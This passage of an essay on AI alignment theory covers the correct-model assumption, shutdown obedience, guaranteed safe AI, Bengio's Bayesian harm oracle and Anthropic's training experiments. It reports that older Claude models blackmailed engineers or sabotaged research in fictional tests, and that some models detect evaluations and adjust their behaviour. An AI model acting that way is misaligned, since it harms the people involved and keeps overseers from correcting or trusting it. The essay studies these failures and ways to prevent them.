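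It also matters whether a small violation of an assumption has a small effect. In Neth's hotel example, if Alice is slightly unreliable, asking her is only slightly less valuable. For Carey's faulty robot, a small difference in the prior can have a large effect. The robot obeys a shutdown order if it assigns even a small prior probability to the correct sign, but never obeys if that probability is zero.

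Assuming perfect coordination may even favour the wrong design. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes experiments by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan with robots that learn from people. A robot can take a person's actions literally, or it can interpret them as deliberate lessons, which is what it would do in an optimal pair of policies. People and robots did better together when the robot took the actions literally, even when the people were trying to teach.

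Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of a guarantee that weakens gradually as the world model's error rate rises. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps but 37 per cent over a million.

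This calculation requires a bound on ε for the actions the system actually takes, and a search for good plans can favour plans that the model misjudges. Suppose a model misclassifies one in a thousand dangerous plans as safe. If an AI proposes a thousand dangerous plans and the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that the model will classify at least one as safe.

A theorem can also be useful because it identifies an assumption that people should check. Milli and colleagues' result about which orders a robot can explain led to their test for missing features. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that an explicit world model at least lets people examine the beliefs about the world that every safety method relies on. For example, a million miles of safe driving is good evidence about a self-driving car only if other drivers don't become more aggressive once they are used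 to such cars.

### Turning the charge on infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism does not need a complete model, but its guarantees are correspondingly weak. Learning can also be slow and take a lot of computation. The only working agent has been tried on toy problems where its hypothesis class included the truth.

Logical induction has similar limits. *ARCHES* credits it with avoiding the unrealistic assumption that an agent's beliefs always obey the laws of probability. But the theory gives no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires.

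Infra-Bayesians can give the same reply that the theorist gives the programmer, and it works as well for them as for assistance games. Their theory includes a part of the problem that assistance games leave out, but they have not yet shown that it helps with that part in practice.

Demski and Garrabrant claim less. They compare agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering, and say they mostly don't try to connect each research problem to a particular way AI could fail. Their work therefore avoids the objection that it solves the wrong engineering problem, but its practical value is harder to test.

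### Where the papers appeared

Another claim about the correct-model assumption is historical, namely that it opened the door to mainstream conferences while work that rejected it stayed on the margins. The main papers give this some support:

| Work | Where it appeared | Correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on assistance games | NIPS 2016 | Assumed |
| Leike and colleagues on the grain of truth | UAI 2016 | Asks when players can have one |
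| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on the off switch | IJCAI 2017 | Assumed |
| Milli and colleagues on obedience | IJCAI 2017 | Assumed in the main theorem, dropped in simulations |
| Everitt and colleagues on agent incentives | AAAI 2021 | Assumed |
| Skalse and Abate on human models | AAAI 2023 | Studies its failure |
| Skalse and Abate on sensitivity | ICLR 2024 | Studies its failure |
| Demski and Garrabrant on embedded agency | Online | Argues that it fails |
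| Diffractor and Vanessa on infra-Bayesianism | Online | Starts from its failure |

The last two works in the table fit the claim, but the others show that conferences did not require the assumption. UAI published a grain-of-truth paper the same year assistance games appeared at NIPS. Both of Skalse and Abate's papers are about misspecification, and they state in the abstract of the AAAI paper that the standard human models are misspecified. Outside AI, Berk's theorem appeared in a leading statistics journal in 1966.

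The works also differ in ways unrelated to the assumption. Demski and Garrabrant call their article an informal survey, and infra-Bayesianism first appeared as a long series of online essays. Skalse and Abate wrote conference papers about an established problem, using definitions that reviewers already knew. They relaxed the assumption about human behaviour but still assumed that the true reward function is in the set the learner considers.

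Showing that the assumption itself helped papers get accepted would require submission and rejection counts for papers with and without it, which a list of published papers doesn't provide. The assumption may have helped indirectly, because it makes short, clean proofs easier. Skalse and Abate's work also supports the defence of starting with the simple case, because they built on the standard models to study how those models fail.

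### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. The model has to cover every effect relevant to the specification.

They rank approaches to world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- Level 0 has no explicit model.
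- Level 1 uses a trained simulator that nobody can inspect.
- Level 2 uses machine-learned causal models that people can test against scientific ones.
- Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 uses models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Level 5 uses no world model, so it avoids the correct-model assumption, but a verifier can then check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause.

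People are too complicated to model exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible human behaviours and checking the system against all of them. They cite Kosoy's work as part of the mathematics for this, so the proposal already borrows from infra-Bayesianism. Suppose a proof shows that a car will not hit any pedestrian who moves at up to 3 metres per second. The proof holds whatever route the pedestrian takes, but it does not cover a faster cyclist. A wider set of behaviours would cover the cyclist too, but it would make the car more hesitant.

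*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models as they go, measure the models' error, and correct departures from the specification.

Dalrymple's programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in 2024 to build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but it has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems because general ones would soon have many of the same abilities. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall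 for critical infrastructure. Ammann adds in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million towards tools for modelling and verification, focusing first on cybersecurity.

Neither document gives the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for the change, but software is a much easier place to start because engineers wrote the system they have to model. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The thesis also proposes monitors that compare new observations with the model while a system runs. A monitor could catch many errors, but not one that first becomes visible as an accident.

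### A cautious Bayesian oracle

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace the fixed world model with a learner that considers many theories. Each theory gives a probability that an action will cause harm, and the learner blocks actions that look too risky. If one of the theories is correct, the learner can avoid underestimating the risk by always using the highest estimate, even if it doesn't know which theory is correct.

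To exclude implausible theories, the learner ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory only if that theory has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never drops the true theory. The true risk is then never higher than the highest estimate among the theories it keeps.

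This requires the true theory to have a nonzero prior (a "grain of truth"), and a small prior can let many theories pass the test. If the true theory has a prior of 0.001 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.00005. When the leading theory has a posterior of one half, nearly 14,000 theories could then pass, and any one of them could block an action.

If the class does not contain the true theory, the guarantee no longer holds. In the earlier three-outcome world, a learner that started from even odds with α at 0.00005 would typically drop H2, the hypothesis that is right about the catastrophe, after about 33 observations, and would then underestimate the risk by a factor of 100. A smaller α would delay this but not prevent it.

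The theories "this causes harm" and "this causes recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so accurate data can't separate them. With a small enough α, the learner will probably keep both, and if the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the learner can try to block the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent considered 1,024 possible reward vectors, all equally likely at the start, and one of them was always correct. When α was near 0, the safeguard blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. Raising α to near 1 made the safeguard block little, and the agent often died. For values in between, the safeguard performed much like one that averaged the theories' estimates. The theorem's formula gives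 no guarantee if α is above about 0.001.

They list partial theories, which explain only some of the evidence, as an open problem. If a bound could work with these theories, the prior would no longer have to include one that is right about everything. Infra-Bayesian laws are hypotheses of this kind, but nobody has yet used them to build such an oracle.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues makes a different choice. It describes a predictor that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior from a fixed set of data. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, and a safeguard withholds answers that it predicts will be harmful. The main theorem is

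P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, and C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but doesn't measure them.

"Dangerous" here means dangerous according to the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues say can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. They treat whether the posterior captures the hazards that matter as a separate question, openly setting misspecification aside to study hidden goals. That is reasonable if hidden goals are the greater danger, but the theorem gives no protection against a hazard that the posterior doesn't capture.

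### Language models and alignment by experiment

Today's language models don't come with a list of hypotheses and an explicit prior that designers could check. Companies mostly train them, test them and change the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how this worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

In tests using fictional scenarios, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Adding more such data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

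They then tried examples in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. These produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

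Training directly on test-like cases was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can hide a problem without fixing it. Matolcsi's policy is a theoretical version of the same failure, since it does well on every environment in its class and badly outside it. But no theorem from either tradition predicted that giving advice would improve a model's own conduct.

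Work on assistance games is more useful for understanding another result from Kutasov and colleagues. They tried selecting good training examples with their preference model, which scores answers by how much people should like them. It did worse than a language model that checked whether the AI had behaved well. The researchers think the preference model was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in this setting. A theory of misspecified human models gives designers a reason to look for such errors, though they could not have used it to predict how large this one would be.

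In their work on agent foundations, Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the limits of testing with a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. If nobody can understand its code, the number of 1s people would have to see to be certain that it will never print a 0 grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. This is a worst case, and developers can learn a great deal about a language model from far fewer tests. But the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites evidence that some models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and more tests of the same kind would not show how such a model behaves when it detects no evaluation.
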